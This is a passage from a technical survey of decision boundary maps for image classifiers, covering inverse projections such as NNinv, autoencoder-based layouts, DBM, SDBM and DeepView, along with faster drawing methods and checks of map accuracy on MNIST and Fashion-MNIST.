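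The researchers then drew decision maps of one MNIST classifier with each inverse projection. With radial basis functions, the maps had ragged, scattered zones and "false islands", patches whose colour matched no significant group of dots nearby. NNinv had far fewer of these. Since the classifier and the dots were the same each time, the islands must have come from the inverse projection. It is less certain that the smoother maps were more faithful. The researchers preferred them partly because earlier work had found that the zones of such classifiers are connected and have fairly smooth boundaries, but a network whose output changes smoothly will tend to produce smooth boundaries whether or not the classifier's own are smooth.

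NNinv averages images that share a place on the plane, as a two-number autoencoder does. A t-SNE layout helps because those images are more often the same digit, and the average of several 4s is usually still a 4. Wang and colleagues have since developed an inverse projection that the user can adjust.

A developer who has projected 16-number codes into two dimensions, instead of raw images, can use a smaller network. It only has to learn a function *h* from the plane to the 16 numbers. The existing decoder *g* turns those numbers into an image and the classifier *f* labels it, so the colour at *z* is f(g(h(z))). The decoder gets full-length codes, although *h* will average codes in the same way that NNinv averages pixels.

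Blumberg and colleagues propose MultiInv, a method for inverting multidimensional scaling and similar projections. It assumes that distances on the plane equal distances in the input space, and locates the image for a point on the map from its distances to known images, much as a satellite receiver finds its position. In *n* dimensions this takes n + 1 reference images, or 785 for MNIST, and a system of 784 equations for each point. Blumberg and colleagues tested the method on data with up to 63 dimensions. It did about as well as other methods on data that were already nearly flat, but on the 63-dimensional set, projected with multidimensional scaling, its error was more than a hundred times theirs. Two dimensions cannot reproduce the distances between MNIST digits, so the method is a poor fit for this task.

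### Training an autoencoder to copy a layout

NNinv provides only the way back, so placing new images takes another network. Dennig, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Autoencoders for Parametric and Invertible Multidimensional Projections*, tested whether one autoencoder could learn both directions. They ran t-SNE on each dataset and trained three designs to copy its layout:

- Two separate networks, one from images to t-SNE positions and one from positions to images.
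- A plain autoencoder with an extra loss term that pulls each image's code towards its t-SNE position.
- A variational autoencoder with a similar term and the usual penalty on the spread of the codes.

The loss of the plain autoencoder was

L = MSE(x, x̂) + ω·MSE(y, ŷ),

where *x* is the image, x̂ the rebuilt image, *y* the t-SNE position and ŷ the code. A larger ω makes the codes follow the t-SNE layout more closely, and a smaller one favours the rebuilt images. The researchers chose ω = 0.5 after trying a range of values, and found that anything from 0.4 to 5 gave similarly low errors. In the variational version, the position term had a weight of 1 and the penalty a weight of 0.1.

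The four datasets were a small synthetic one of two interlocking rings in three dimensions, a set of motion-sensor readings with 561 dimensions, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For each design and dataset, Dennig and colleagues trained ten times for 50 passes, each time with a different random 80 per cent of the data, and measured the errors on the remaining 20 per cent. These were the average errors of the decoded data:

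| Dataset | Separate networks | Plain autoencoder | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings | 0.228 | 0.033 | 0.118 |
| Motion sensors | 0.398 | 0.357 | 0.420 |
| MNIST | 0.720 | 0.744 | 0.847 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.459 | 0.525 | 0.556 |

The errors look large because the researchers standardised the data, rescaling each pixel to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A network that output the average image every time would score about 1 or slightly less, so even the best design recovered less than 30 per cent of the variation on MNIST. Standardising also gives a pixel near the edge, which is dark in only a few images, as much weight as one in the middle. These errors are therefore not comparable with the 0.0440 that the two-number autoencoder scored on ordinary pixels.

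Training the two directions together helped on the rings and the sensor data but not on the images. On MNIST, the gap of 0.024 between the separate networks and the plain autoencoder is small compared with the standard deviation of the autoencoder's error over the ten runs, which was 0.052. The variational autoencoder was clearly worse. The separate networks also placed new MNIST digits closest to their t-SNE positions, with an error of 0.039, compared with 0.053 for the variational autoencoder and 0.074 for the plain one.

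Dennig and colleagues conclude that joint training generally gives smoother inverse projections, but their results support this mainly for the variational autoencoder. They measured smoothness with gradient maps, which show how much the decoded image changes from one pixel of the map to the next. The variational autoencoder had the lowest average change on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the sensor data, but the separate networks gave smoother maps than the plain autoencoder on all three. Smoothness also makes some decoded images less realistic. Along a line between clusters of clothing, the variational autoencoder produced a shirt with the shadow of a boot.

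In a follow-up, *DE-VAE*, Dennig and Keim (2025) trained autoencoders to copy a UMAP layout of MNIST. A plain autoencoder again rebuilt the test digits best, with a loss of 127, against 135 to 138 for three variational versions that used a different penalty. Dennig and Keim also decoded 25 evenly spaced points of the plane. They judged the images from the variational versions to be clearer than the plain autoencoder's, and those from UMAP's built-in inverse to be the least clear. They compared only 25 images, by eye, but the result suggests that the method with the lowest error on real digits need not give the most digit-like images in the gaps between them. Neither study included an autoencoder that was free to choose its own layout, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost by copying one from t-SNE or UMAP.

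### Choosing between the options

| Option | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with a two-number code | Both directions from one training run, with a layout suited to rebuilding images | Blurred images, and digits that overlap |
| Slice through a longer code | Sharper images near real codes, with no further training | Almost all real images lie off the slice, and there are many slices to choose from |
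| PCA | Exact formulas in both directions and the same layout every time | A flat decoded surface and heavy overlap between digits |
| UMAP with its built-in inverse | Tight clusters and both directions from one tool | Less clear images than an autoencoder's, and wide gaps |
| t-SNE or UMAP with NNinv | Well-separated digits and a fast map from any layout | Another network to train, and unreliable distances between clusters |
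| Plain autoencoder that copies a layout | Places new images and decodes positions with one network | No gain in accuracy over separate networks on MNIST |
| Variational autoencoder that copies a layout | The smoothest changes across the map | The least accurate rebuilt images |
| MultiInv | Simple geometry and no training | Large errors when the plane cannot preserve distances |

t-SNE with NNinv is a reasonable alternative to the two-number autoencoder for an overview of how a classifier treats all ten digits, especially if the autoencoder keeps putting 4s and 9s in the same place. A slice through one image's longer code is better for seeing what surrounds that image, because the decoder can rebuild the image more accurately and the map therefore starts close to the original. The two kinds of map can differ for the same classifier because each colours a different set of decoded images.

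## Colouring the plane by the classifier's labels

Given a projection and an inverse projection, a short program can draw the decision map. The example here uses a variational autoencoder with a two-number code and plots the plane of codes from −4 to 4 in both dimensions at 500 by 500 pixels.

### The steps

1. Encode the test images and choose a plotting range that contains nearly all the codes. If the codes follow the autoencoder's prior, the square from −4 to 4 holds more than 99.9 per cent of them.
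2. Lay a grid over the range. A width of 8 divided by 500 gives a step of 0.016, and the grid has 250,000 points, one at the centre of each pixel.
3. Decode every grid point *z* into an image *g*(*z*). At four bytes per number, the 250,000 images take up 784 megabytes, so it is easier to work in batches of, say, 10,000.
4. Convert the decoded images to the format of the classifier's training images.
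5. Run the classifier on them and store all ten scores, not only the winning label.
6. Give each pixel the colour of the digit with the highest score.
7. Draw the real test images on top as dots, each at its position *e*(*x*).

Step 4 is easy to get wrong because the decoder outputs 784 numbers between 0 and 1, while the classifier may require a 28-by-28 array or values from 0 to 255. Many MNIST programs also subtract the average pixel value, 0.1307, and divide by the standard deviation, 0.3081, which turns a grey of 0.6 into 1.52. If the formats don't match, the classifier still labels every image, and the map may look plausible. To test the conversion, the developer can apply it to real test images and check that the classifier reaches its usual accuracy.

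A neural network also has to be in evaluation mode. Some networks have layers that, during training, switch off random units or rescale each image using the other images in its batch. If these layers stay in training mode, a pixel's colour can depend on chance or on which pixels share its batch.

In step 7, the map can end up upside down under the dots, because image files usually store the top row first, while the vertical axis of a scatter plot runs upwards. Comparing the colours under a few dots with the computed labels *f*(*g*(*e*(*x*))) shows whether the map is flipped.

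The dots also need colours, and *DeepView* (Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, 2019) gives each one the colour of its image's true label. If the classifier gives the image a different label, *DeepView* adds a cross in that label's colour. The viewer can then see the true digit, the classifier's label for the original image and, in the background, the classifier's label for that point on the map.

### One pixel worked through

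The pixel in column 301 and row 201, counting from the top left, has its centre at

z = (−4 + 300.5 × 0.016, 4 − 200.5 × 0.016) = (0.808, 0.792).

Suppose the decoder turns this code into an open-topped 4 with a faint grey stroke across the top. The classifier gives it a score of 4.1 for "4", 3.9 for "9" and 0 for each of the other eight digits. The exponentials of these scores are 60.3, 49.4 and eight times 1, which add up to 117.7. The softmax confidences are therefore

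60.3 / 117.7 ≈ 51 per cent for "4" and 49.4 / 117.7 ≈ 42 per cent for "9",

with just under 1 per cent for each of the others.

The pixel gets the colour for "4". A pixel with a score of 12 for "4" and 0 for every other digit would get the same colour, although the classifier's confidence would be above 99.99 per cent. If the decoder had made the top stroke slightly darker in the first pixel's image, the score for "9" might have risen by 0.2, enough to overtake "4" and change the pixel's colour.

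### What brightness can show

A pixel's hue shows its label, so its brightness can show a second quantity, most simply the classifier's confidence. In *SDBM*, Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues draw pixels darker as the confidence falls, so the pixel above would have about half of full brightness. On motion-sensor data, their map of a neural network was bright almost everywhere, with very thin dark bands along the boundaries between labels. Neural networks are often confident even about noise, so their confidence mainly outlines these boundaries and gives little warning of unreliable labels elsewhere.

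Brightness can also make the colours harder to tell apart. Oliveira and colleagues use the tab20 palette, which contains light and dark shades of the same hues, so a viewer could mistake a darkened light blue for the palette's darker blue. Using ten clearly different hues avoids this problem.

Entropy takes all ten confidences into account. Its formula is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

which is 0 when one digit has all the confidence and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 when all ten digits are equal. The table compares the pixel above with another that also has a confidence of 51 per cent for "4" but shares the rest equally among the other nine digits. The margin is the gap between the two highest confidences.

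| Measure | Near tie between 4 and 9 | Rest shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 51% | 51% |
| Entropy | 1.03 | 1.76 |
| Margin | 9 points | 46 points |

Confidence gives the two pixels the same brightness. Entropy separates them, but it marks the near tie as less uncertain. The margin is better for finding places where a small change would alter the label.

None of these measures shows whether the decoded image resembles any real one. Wang, Grosu and Telea, in *Computing Fast and Accurate Maps for Explaining Classification Models*, describe a map of the distance to the nearest training image,

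d(z) = minₓ ‖g(z) − x‖,

which can reveal places where the classifier is confident but far from its training data. However, a blurred image can look deceptively close to the data. For any group of images, the mean squared distance from their average to the images is half the mean squared distance between two images drawn at random from the group. A grey average of several digits is therefore typically about 29 per cent closer to those digits than they are to one another, even if nobody could read it.

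Brightness can also show how far the decoded image is from the nearest decision boundary in the input space. Wang and colleagues define this distance as the length of the smallest change to *g*(*z*) that gives it a different label. It is not the distance to the nearest colour change on the map, because the decoder stretches some parts of the plane and compresses others. Nobody has an exact formula for the boundary of a typical classifier, so Rodrigues and colleagues tried three estimates:

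- Find the nearest pixel of another colour, and search the straight line between the two decoded images for the point where the label changes. Five halvings locate that point to within 1/32 of the line's length.
- Do the same search, but towards the nearest real image that the classifier labels differently.
- Search for an adversarial example, an image altered as little as possible to change its label.

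All three tend to overestimate the distance, because the nearest part of the boundary may lie in a direction the search did not try. Rodrigues and colleagues preferred the estimate based on real images as the best compromise between quality and speed. The adversarial search was far slower, and on Fashion-MNIST it found tiny distances almost everywhere. The searches towards other images had missed those nearby boundaries. A pixel that appears deep inside a zone on such a map may therefore still be very close to a boundary.

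To draw the distance *d*, Rodrigues and colleagues set the brightness to

V = 0.1 + 0.9(1 − d / d_max)ᵏ.

With k = 2, a pixel on a boundary has a brightness of 1, a pixel at half the maximum distance has 0.325, and the farthest pixel has 0.1. Boundaries are therefore bright on these maps, but they are dark on those of Oliveira and colleagues, so a decision map needs a legend for brightness as well as hue. Rodrigues and colleagues also made a version with repeating bands, like the contour lines on a map. The bands are narrow where the distance changes quickly.

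If the decoder and the classifier are both neural networks, the program can also calculate how fast each score changes as *z* moves. By the chain rule, the derivative of a score with respect to *z* is its derivative with respect to the 784 image pixels multiplied by the derivative of those pixels with respect to *z*. At the plot pixel in the worked example, the scores for "4" and "9" differ by 0.2. If this difference shrinks by 5 per unit of distance on the plane, the boundary is about 0.2 / 5 = 0.04 away, or two and a half plot pixels. The estimate assumes the rate stays constant over that distance.

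Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2024), in *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps*, argue that plain decision maps need extra information to be useful. They tested their additional views on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training set, and found that the views would help both to carry out such an attack and to prevent one. Wang and colleagues credit this work with a map of how sensitive a classifier is to mislabelled examples. An ordinary decision map cannot show this sensitivity because it is coloured only by the finished classifier's labels.

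### Classifiers that read the code

Some plots of coloured zones do not use a decoder. In the convolutional supervised autoencoder of Nellas and colleagues, a small classifier network, *c*, takes the latent code as its input. If the code has two numbers, the program can feed each grid point *z* straight to *c* and colour it by *c*(*z*).

The complete model labels an image *x* as *c*(*e*(*x*)), which is also the colour at the image's dot on the plane. The colour under a dot therefore always matches the model's label for the original image, for every image in the input space, including static. On a map of *f*(*g*(*z*)), the two may differ.

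But the plot shows a different model from an ordinary classifier *f*, which can use all 784 pixels, whereas *c* receives only two numbers. The model of Nellas and colleagues classified 97.5 per cent of the MNIST test set correctly, compared with 98.7 per cent for an ordinary convolutional network of the same design. With a ten-number code it also reached 98.7 per cent, but its zones then no longer fit on a plane.

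Its zones on the two-number plane had nearly straight boundaries. Joint training had moved the codes until the digits were easy to separate, so the straight lines aren't evidence that *f* has simple boundaries. When Nellas and colleagues trained the autoencoder and the classifier independently, accuracy on MNIST was only 69.7 per cent, even with ten-number codes.

A developer could train *c* to predict *f*'s labels instead of the true ones. They would then have to measure how often *c*(*e*(*x*)) agrees with *f*(*x*), and any disagreement would limit what the plot can show about *f*.

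### DBM, SDBM and DeepView

Three published methods draw maps of classifiers that take full images. They differ mainly in how they arrange the images on the plane and decode the positions between them.

DBM (decision boundary map) works with any projection and learns the inverse separately. The original version required a minimum number of samples per pixel. It used the real images that landed in the pixel and added decoded ones if there were too few. The hue showed the label, and the saturation showed how much the labels varied within the pixel. The colour under a dot could therefore come partly from *f*(*x*), the label of the real image. Later versions decode a single image per pixel, as in the steps above.

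To choose a projection for DBM, Rodrigues and colleagues drew 112 maps, one for each pairing of 28 projections with four classifiers. The classifiers told T-shirts from ankle boots almost perfectly, so a good map should show two compact zones with a smooth border. The team judged the maps by eye, then tried the best five projections on all ten types of clothing. They recommend t-SNE or UMAP, preferably UMAP because it is faster, with NNInv as the inverse.

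Even these maps had small islands caused by badly placed images. Rodrigues and colleagues reduced them by leaving out the 15 to 20 per cent of images whose neighbours on the plane least matched their neighbours in the input space. At 20 per cent, that is 12,000 of 60,000 MNIST digits. The zones keep their overall shape and their edges become smoother, but some of the discarded digits may be the ambiguous ones that a developer most wants to see.

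SDBM (supervised decision boundary maps) trains the SSNP autoencoder with the true labels. Oliveira and colleagues used it to decode a grid of 300 by 300 pixels. For logistic regression on ten types of clothing, an older DBM map made with UMAP and iLAMP looked like noise, while the SDBM map had clear zones. Logistic regression has flat decision boundaries, so most of that noise must have come from the projection and its inverse.

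SSNP learns its layout from the dataset's labels, not the classifier's outputs. A developer can therefore draw several classifiers on the same layout, where any difference in colour is a difference between the classifiers. In a comparison of four classifiers on news articles, three had low confidence in a corner of the maps that had no training examples, but the fourth, a support vector machine, had high confidence. Oliveira and colleagues concluded that the support vector machine was probably wrong there. Its confidence is suspicious, but nobody can check the label without real articles from that corner. A later study, *Stability Analysis of Supervised Decision Boundary Maps* (Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues, 2023), reports that the maps are also stable when the classifier's training set changes.

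DeepView instead uses the classifier to arrange the images. To measure the distance between two images, it places equally spaced points p₀, p₁, …, pₙ on the straight line between them and computes

d ≈ Σᵢ [(1 − λ)·D(f(pᵢ₋₁), f(pᵢ)) + λ·‖pᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ‖].

Here *f* is the classifier's full list of confidences, and *D* measures how much two such lists differ. The second term is the ordinary distance between the images. Schulz and colleagues set λ to 0.65. If the line between two 4s passes through the zone for 9, the confidences change on the way in and again on the way out, so the distance grows even though both ends have the same label. DeepView then runs UMAP on these distances. Its inverse projection computes each image as a weighted average of learned reference images, giving more weight to those with nearby positions. The map shows the label as hue and the entropy as intensity.

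This layout can reveal classifier behaviour that pixel distances would hide. Schulz and colleagues trained a clothing classifier on data with a backdoor, a small pattern that made the classifier label other items as trousers. The classifier was still 90 per cent accurate on clean test images, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor. They mapped 600 test images, including 20 with the pattern. Some bags appeared next to the trousers, and the decoded images from that area showed bags with the pattern in one corner.

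The distances depend on the classifier, so retraining or replacing it moves the dots and changes the decoded surface. If the zone for 4 is larger on the second map, the classifier may be labelling more images as 4, or UMAP may have spread the same images over a larger area. To compare two classifiers, a developer should plot both sets of labels on one fixed layout, or run both classifiers on the same real images and count the labels that differ.

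DeepView also places images with similar confidences close together, so clean zones are partly a result of the method. If the classifier confidently misreads a 4 as a 9, DeepView will tend to put it among the 9s, where only the colour of its dot shows the mistake. A plain autoencoder might put it among the 4s.

### Cost and faster maps

With *N* real images and *R* pixels, a decision map costs

N·C_e + R·(C_g + C_f),

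where the *C*s are the costs of projecting, decoding and classifying one image. The number of pixels usually matters most, since a map of 500 by 500 pixels has 25 times as many pixels as MNIST has test images. Doubling the width and height of the map quadruples the second term.

Oliveira and colleagues timed SDBM at about 7 seconds for a map of 300 by 300 pixels with 500-dimensional data, compared with about 5 minutes for a version of DBM that used the slower iLAMP instead of NNInv. Wang and colleagues say that most current methods take about 10 seconds for 250 by 250 pixels on an ordinary PC, and that DeepView takes several hours. Schulz and colleagues computed the distances for their clothing map of 600 images in about 90 seconds, but the number of distances grows with the square of the number of images, so 10,000 images would take about 7 hours at the same rate.

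A faster program can skip most of the pixels inside large zones. Grosu, Wang and Telea (2024), in *Computing Fast and Accurate Decision Boundary Maps*, introduced such a method for labels and confidence, and Wang and colleagues extended it to other quantities. Their preferred version, binary split, works as follows:

1. Divide the map into 32 by 32 square blocks, then decode and classify only the centre of each.
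2. Compare each block's label with those of the blocks above, below, left and right of it.
3. If all the labels agree, fill the whole block with that colour.
4. If any label differs, split the block into four and classify the new centres.
5. Repeat until no block needs splitting or the blocks are single pixels.

On a map of 512 by 512 pixels, the starting blocks are 16 pixels wide. If a single straight boundary runs from top to bottom, the method classifies about 4,900 images instead of 262,144. The measured speedup is smaller because real maps have more boundaries and the method adds overhead. Wang and colleagues report a speedup of about one order of magnitude in their summary and roughly five times in their discussion. The speedup also depends on the inverse projection. The method was only 15 per cent faster with t-SNE and iLAMP, whose maps have very ragged boundaries.

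On an MNIST map of 256 by 256 pixels, Wang and colleagues count 8 wrong pixels out of 65,536, or 0.012 per cent, although one of their figures gives 0.001 per cent. Even with so low an overall error, the method can miss a whole zone. When block centres are 16 pixels apart, an island up to 15 pixels wide can lie between them without touching any. If the surrounding labels agree, the method never finds the island, and losing one of 100 pixels adds only 0.04 per cent to the error. Computing every pixel avoids this problem, and starting with smaller blocks reduces it.

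Neighbouring values of quantities such as the distance to the boundary are rarely equal, so Wang and colleagues split a block when its value and those of its neighbours differ by more than a threshold. The threshold is about 4–6 per cent of the quantity's range for the largest blocks and 10–15 per cent for the smallest, which avoids needless splitting. This made the maps up to about ten times faster to compute. It helps most with the distance to the boundary, because each pixel needs its own search.

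## Checking the map against real images

A developer can check a decision map with images that were not used to train the autoencoder or the classifier, such as the 10,000 MNIST test images. Testing the autoencoder first, then the autoencoder and classifier together, and then the finished map works best, because a fault found in an early test often explains faults found in later ones.

### Checks at the dots

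The *round-trip error*, *E*, is the autoencoder's training loss, the average squared difference per pixel, computed on *N* test images. It is hard to interpret without a baseline. MNIST pixels have a standard deviation of 0.3081, so a decoder that always returned one uniform grey would have an error of at least 0.3081² ≈ 0.095. A decoder that always returned the average training image would have a somewhat lower error. If *E* is close to the error for the average image, the code carries almost no information about the digit.

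Colouring each test dot by its own error shows where the errors are, which an average does not. Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues (2021) did this in *UnProjection* for points on a sphere flattened onto a plane. With t-SNE and UMAP, which split the sphere open, the errors were largest along the edges of the split. With PCA, they were largest in the middle, where points from opposite sides of the sphere overlap.

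A low round-trip error does not guarantee the right label. Closing the top of an open 4 may turn it into a 9, but might only change ten pixels from white to black. That would add 10 / 784 ≈ 0.013 to the image's error, less than a third of the 0.0440 typical of a two-number autoencoder.

The second check therefore brings in the classifier. It counts how often the rebuilt image gets the same label as the original:

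A = (1 / N) · #{i : f(g(e(xᵢ))) = f(xᵢ)},

where # means "the number of". Wang (2025), in *Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models*, a doctoral thesis, calls this data consistency. It does not use the true labels, so it measures how well the map represents the classifier, whether or not the classifier is right. A decoder that gave the same image everywhere would still agree with about one label in ten on MNIST, so a value near 10 per cent means complete failure.

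Overall agreement can be high even when the map is unreliable for a particular pair of digits. A ten-by-ten table of the classifier's label for each image, *f*(*x*), against its label for the rebuilt image, *f*(*g*(*e*(*x*))), shows which labels change. If 30 per cent of the 4s are labelled 9 after rebuilding, the map is a poor guide to the boundary between 4 and 9, even if overall agreement is 95 per cent. Agreement can also be high when the rebuilt images look little like the originals, because it measures only whether the label stays the same.

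The third check, *map accuracy*, uses the finished picture. For each test image, the program finds the pixel that contains *e*(*xᵢ*) and compares its colour with the classifier's label for the original:

M = (1 / N) · #{i : the pixel at e(xᵢ) has the colour of f(xᵢ)}.

On a fine grid, *M* should be close to *A*, because a pixel's colour can differ from the label at the dot's exact position only near a boundary. If *A* is 95 per cent and *M* is 20 per cent, the fault is probably in the drawing. For example, the map may be upside down relative to the dots.

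Watkin and colleagues define map accuracy using the classifier's labels, as in the formula above, but Wang uses the true labels, so Wang's score combines the classifier's mistakes with the map's. In one of Wang's examples, a classifier identified types of ore deposit from trace elements in the mineral pyrite. It was 91 per cent accurate on test samples, agreement was 90 per cent, and map accuracy with true labels was 88 per cent. A low score with true labels can just mean that the classifier is poor. Wang found this with TabNet, a network designed for tables of data, which classified clothing images badly although agreement was relatively high.

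For single digits, Watkin and colleagues adapt two standard measures. Map recall for 4 is the share of images labelled 4 that land on the colour for 4. Map precision is the share of images on that colour that have the label 4. A digit whose colour covers too much of the map tends to have high recall and low precision.

These checks all need a real image at the point they test, so they can't test the gaps between images. A decoder that rebuilt every test digit perfectly but produced static everywhere else would still pass them all. On a 500 by 500 map, the 10,000 test images can occupy at most 4 per cent of the pixels.

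### Checks at every pixel and across seeds

The fourth check starts from the plane, so it also covers the gaps. It decodes each point *z*, encodes the resulting image, and measures how far the new position is from the old one:

r(z) = ‖e(g(z)) − z‖.

If *r* is large, the encoder would place an image like *g*(*z*) somewhere else on the map. The colour at *z* is then a poor guide to the real images that land there. The check needs an encoder that can place new images, so it does not work with ordinary t-SNE unless the developer trains a network to copy the layout.

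Espadoto and colleagues show the result as a picture by giving each corner of the plane its own hue, blending the hues in between, and colouring every pixel by the place it returns to. Pixels that move farther are brighter. If every pixel returned to its starting point, the picture would be a smooth blend of the four hues. On an MNIST map of 400 by 400 pixels, NNInv came close to this blend. They concluded that NNInv can decode the whole plane without large errors.

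That conclusion is stronger than the check can support. PCA places an image *x* at

e(x) = (u₁·(x − m), u₂·(x − m))

and decodes (a, b) as m + a·u₁ + b·u₂. The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so encoding the decoded image gives exactly (a, b) again. PCA therefore has *r* = 0 everywhere if the program does not clip the pixel values, although it rebuilds MNIST digits worse than an autoencoder does. A small *r* shows that the encoder and decoder match each other. It does not show that the decoded image looks like a digit.

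Wang applies the same idea to labels. *Map consistency* is the share of pixels whose label survives one trip through the encoder and decoder. *Class stability* is the fraction of trips, out of a maximum of ten, before the label changes, averaged over the map. On an artificial dataset of five well-separated clusters, DBM, SDBM and DeepView all scored 100 per cent on the checks that use real data. Their class stability was 0.99, 0.80 and 0.99 respectively, so the checks on real data did not detect a weakness in SDBM's map.

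The fifth check is to train the autoencoder again with several new random seeds, keeping the classifier the same. The layouts will differ, so comparing the maps pixel by pixel is useless, but the developer can compare the labels at the test images. For two seeds *s* and *t*, the agreement is

R(s, t) = (1 / N) · #{i : f(g_s(e_s(xᵢ))) = f(g_t(e_t(xᵢ)))}.

A low value means the colours under many dots depend on the seed. Counting the separate pieces of each zone also helps, because an island that appears in only one of five runs is more likely to come from the autoencoder than from the classifier.

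Espadoto and colleagues trained each NNInv design three times, and the best one for MNIST had an average absolute error of 0.0624 per pixel, with a standard deviation of only 0.0004. Two autoencoders with errors that close could still arrange the digits quite differently. Repeating the training also can't reveal a fault that every run shares, such as 4s and 9s blending because the code has only two numbers.

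### Why equal distances on the plot are unequal in the input space

If the encoder stretches part of the plane and the decoder reverses the stretch, the rebuilt images stay the same. The autoencoder can therefore rebuild the plotted images accurately even if distances on the map misrepresent how far apart the images are.

Suppose *z* moves by a small step *dz*. The decoder's *Jacobian*, *J*, is a table of 784 rows and two columns that lists how fast each pixel changes as each coordinate of *z* increases. The image changes by approximately *J dz*, and the squared length of that change is

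‖dx‖² = dzᵀ(JᵀJ)dz.

JᵀJ is a two-by-two matrix, so a few numbers describe the distortion at each point. At a point where the diagonal entries are 16 and 1 and the other two are 0, a step of 0.1 to the right changes the image by 0.1 × √16 = 0.4, but a step of 0.1 upwards changes it by only 0.1. If both diagonal entries are 1 at another point, either step changes the image by 0.1. So the plot's scale varies with both position and direction.

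The decoder also scales areas unevenly, multiplying the area of a small patch by √det(JᵀJ), which is 4 at the first point and 1 at the second. A zone's area on the decoded surface is the sum of its pixels' areas, each multiplied by this factor. Unlike the zone's area on the plot, this sum does not depend on how the autoencoder stretched the plane.

A *gradient map* is a discrete version of the same calculation. If *w* is the width of a pixel, Espadoto and colleagues compute

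Dₓ = [g(z + (w, 0)) − g(z − (w, 0))] / 2w,

do the same vertically to get D_y, and colour the pixel by

D = √(‖Dₓ‖² + ‖D_y‖²).

As *w* shrinks, Dₓ and D_y approach the two columns of *J*, and D² approaches the sum of the diagonal entries of JᵀJ. In the example, *D* is √17 ≈ 4.1 at the first point and √2 ≈ 1.4 at the second. The program has already decoded the neighbouring pixels to draw the decision map, so a gradient map takes little extra computation. But *D* doesn't show how the change depends on direction. Wang leaves out the division by *w*, so Wang's values measure change per pixel and roughly halve when the map has twice as many pixels across.

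A bright line on a gradient map shows where the decoded image changes abruptly. In *UnProjection*, the map of a sphere flattened by t-SNE had bright lines where t-SNE had torn the surface open. Two points on opposite sides of such a line were close on the plot but far apart on the sphere. A sphere cannot be flattened onto a plane without tears or overlaps. Dark areas can also mean that the decoder has failed, because a decoder that returned the same blurred digit everywhere would have a gradient of zero.

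In *Geometric Autoencoders*, Nazari, Damrich and Hamprecht (2023) trained a plain autoencoder on points scattered over the Earth's land. Distortion in the resulting plot made North and South America each look larger than Eurasia and Africa combined. The round-trip error was still low because the decoder shrank the Americas back. In their MNIST plot, the 2s took up about as much room as all the other digits together. The researchers found that the codes start out crowded around the origin, and that some digits spread outwards during training while others stay near the origin.

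Ellipses drawn at regular intervals across the plot make distortion visible. Each ellipse marks the steps from its center that change the image by the same amount. At the point with entries 16 and 1, the ellipse would be a quarter as wide as it is tall. For an autoencoder trained with UMAP's loss, the ellipses showed that the decoder shrank the white space between clusters, so the plot exaggerated how separate the clusters were.

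Their geometric autoencoder reduces the distortion by adding a penalty to the reconstruction error:

L = L_rec + α·Var[log det(JᵀJ)],

with α = 0.1. The program computes the variance over the codes of each training batch. It is zero when the decoder enlarges areas by the same factor at every code. Because of the logarithm, the overall scale does not matter. Doubling all the decoder's outputs multiplies the determinant by 16 everywhere, which adds the same constant to every logarithm and leaves the variance unchanged.

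With this penalty, the ten digits took up roughly equal areas. Nazari and colleagues ranked seven methods on six measures of layout quality over five datasets. The geometric autoencoder had the best average rank, 2.9, compared with 4.0 for UMAP, 4.7 for t-SNE and 5.2 for the plain autoencoder. They evaluated the methods on the same data used to train them. The plain autoencoder had a lower reconstruction error than the geometric one.

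The decoder can scale areas equally across the map and still distort distances. If JᵀJ is diagonal with entries 16 and 1/16, its determinant is 1, but the decoder stretches one direction fourfold and shrinks the other to a quarter. The penalty also applies only at the codes of training images, so the gaps between them may remain distorted.

### Where classifiers disagree

*UnProjection* also uses decoded images to compare classifiers. Espadoto and colleagues took only the 1s and 7s from MNIST and used a varied group of classifiers, from logistic regression and decision trees to support vector machines. For each pixel of the map, every classifier voted on whether the decoded image was a 1 or a 7. One digit had red and the other blue, and the colour became paler as the vote got closer, ending in white for a tie. (The paper says there were nine classifiers but lists ten. Only an even number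 can tie.)

UMAP left a wide gap between the two digits, which made the task look easy, but the classifiers disagreed about the images in that gap. With t-SNE, the gap was narrow and the boundary was sharp, so the width of a gap on the plot is a poor guide to how clearly the classifiers separate two digits.

Where the classifiers disagree, the label depends on which classifier the developer chose. Agreement is only limited evidence that the label is correct, because classifiers trained on the same digits can make the same mistake on an unfamiliar image.

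### A comparison of DBM, SDBM and DeepView

Researchers mostly judged decision maps by eye until 2023, when Wang, Machado and Telea compared three methods using measures like those above. Their study, *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, is also included in Wang's thesis. One of the three methods, DBM, used UMAP as its projection and NNInv as the inverse.

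The researchers tested each method with four classifiers: logistic regression, a random forest of 200 decision trees, a support vector machine, and a neural network with three hidden layers of 200 units. They used four real datasets and trained each classifier on 5,000 samples. DeepView failed to run with the support vector machine on any of the datasets, which left 44 of the 48 combinations of method, classifier and dataset.

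No method was best throughout:

| Dataset | Dimensions | Best overall scores |
|---|---|---|
| Motion sensors | 561 | SDBM and DeepView, with DBM slightly behind |
| MNIST | 784 | DBM |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | SDBM |
| Reuters news articles | 5,000 | DeepView |

DBM's success on MNIST is surprising because it is the only one of the three methods that arranges the images without using labels or the classifier. However, it failed on the news articles. Scores depended more on the dataset than on the classifier, although maps of random forests generally scored lower than maps of the other classifiers, especially on MNIST.

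SDBM's gradient maps were the smoothest, while DeepView's had sharp peaks and lines between clusters. The averaged smoothness score hardly showed this difference because the researchers had scaled it by the largest gradient on any of the maps, and DeepView's peaks were so high that almost every map scored close to 1. DeepView's scores also dropped noticeably from training to test data, which is a good reason to use test images for the checks.

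The methods differed more clearly in speed. SDBM took less than 10 seconds on average to train on artificial datasets of various sizes. DeepView took more than 2.7 hours with a support vector machine on 5,000 samples of 500 dimensions, and it could not draw maps larger than 150 by 150 pixels.

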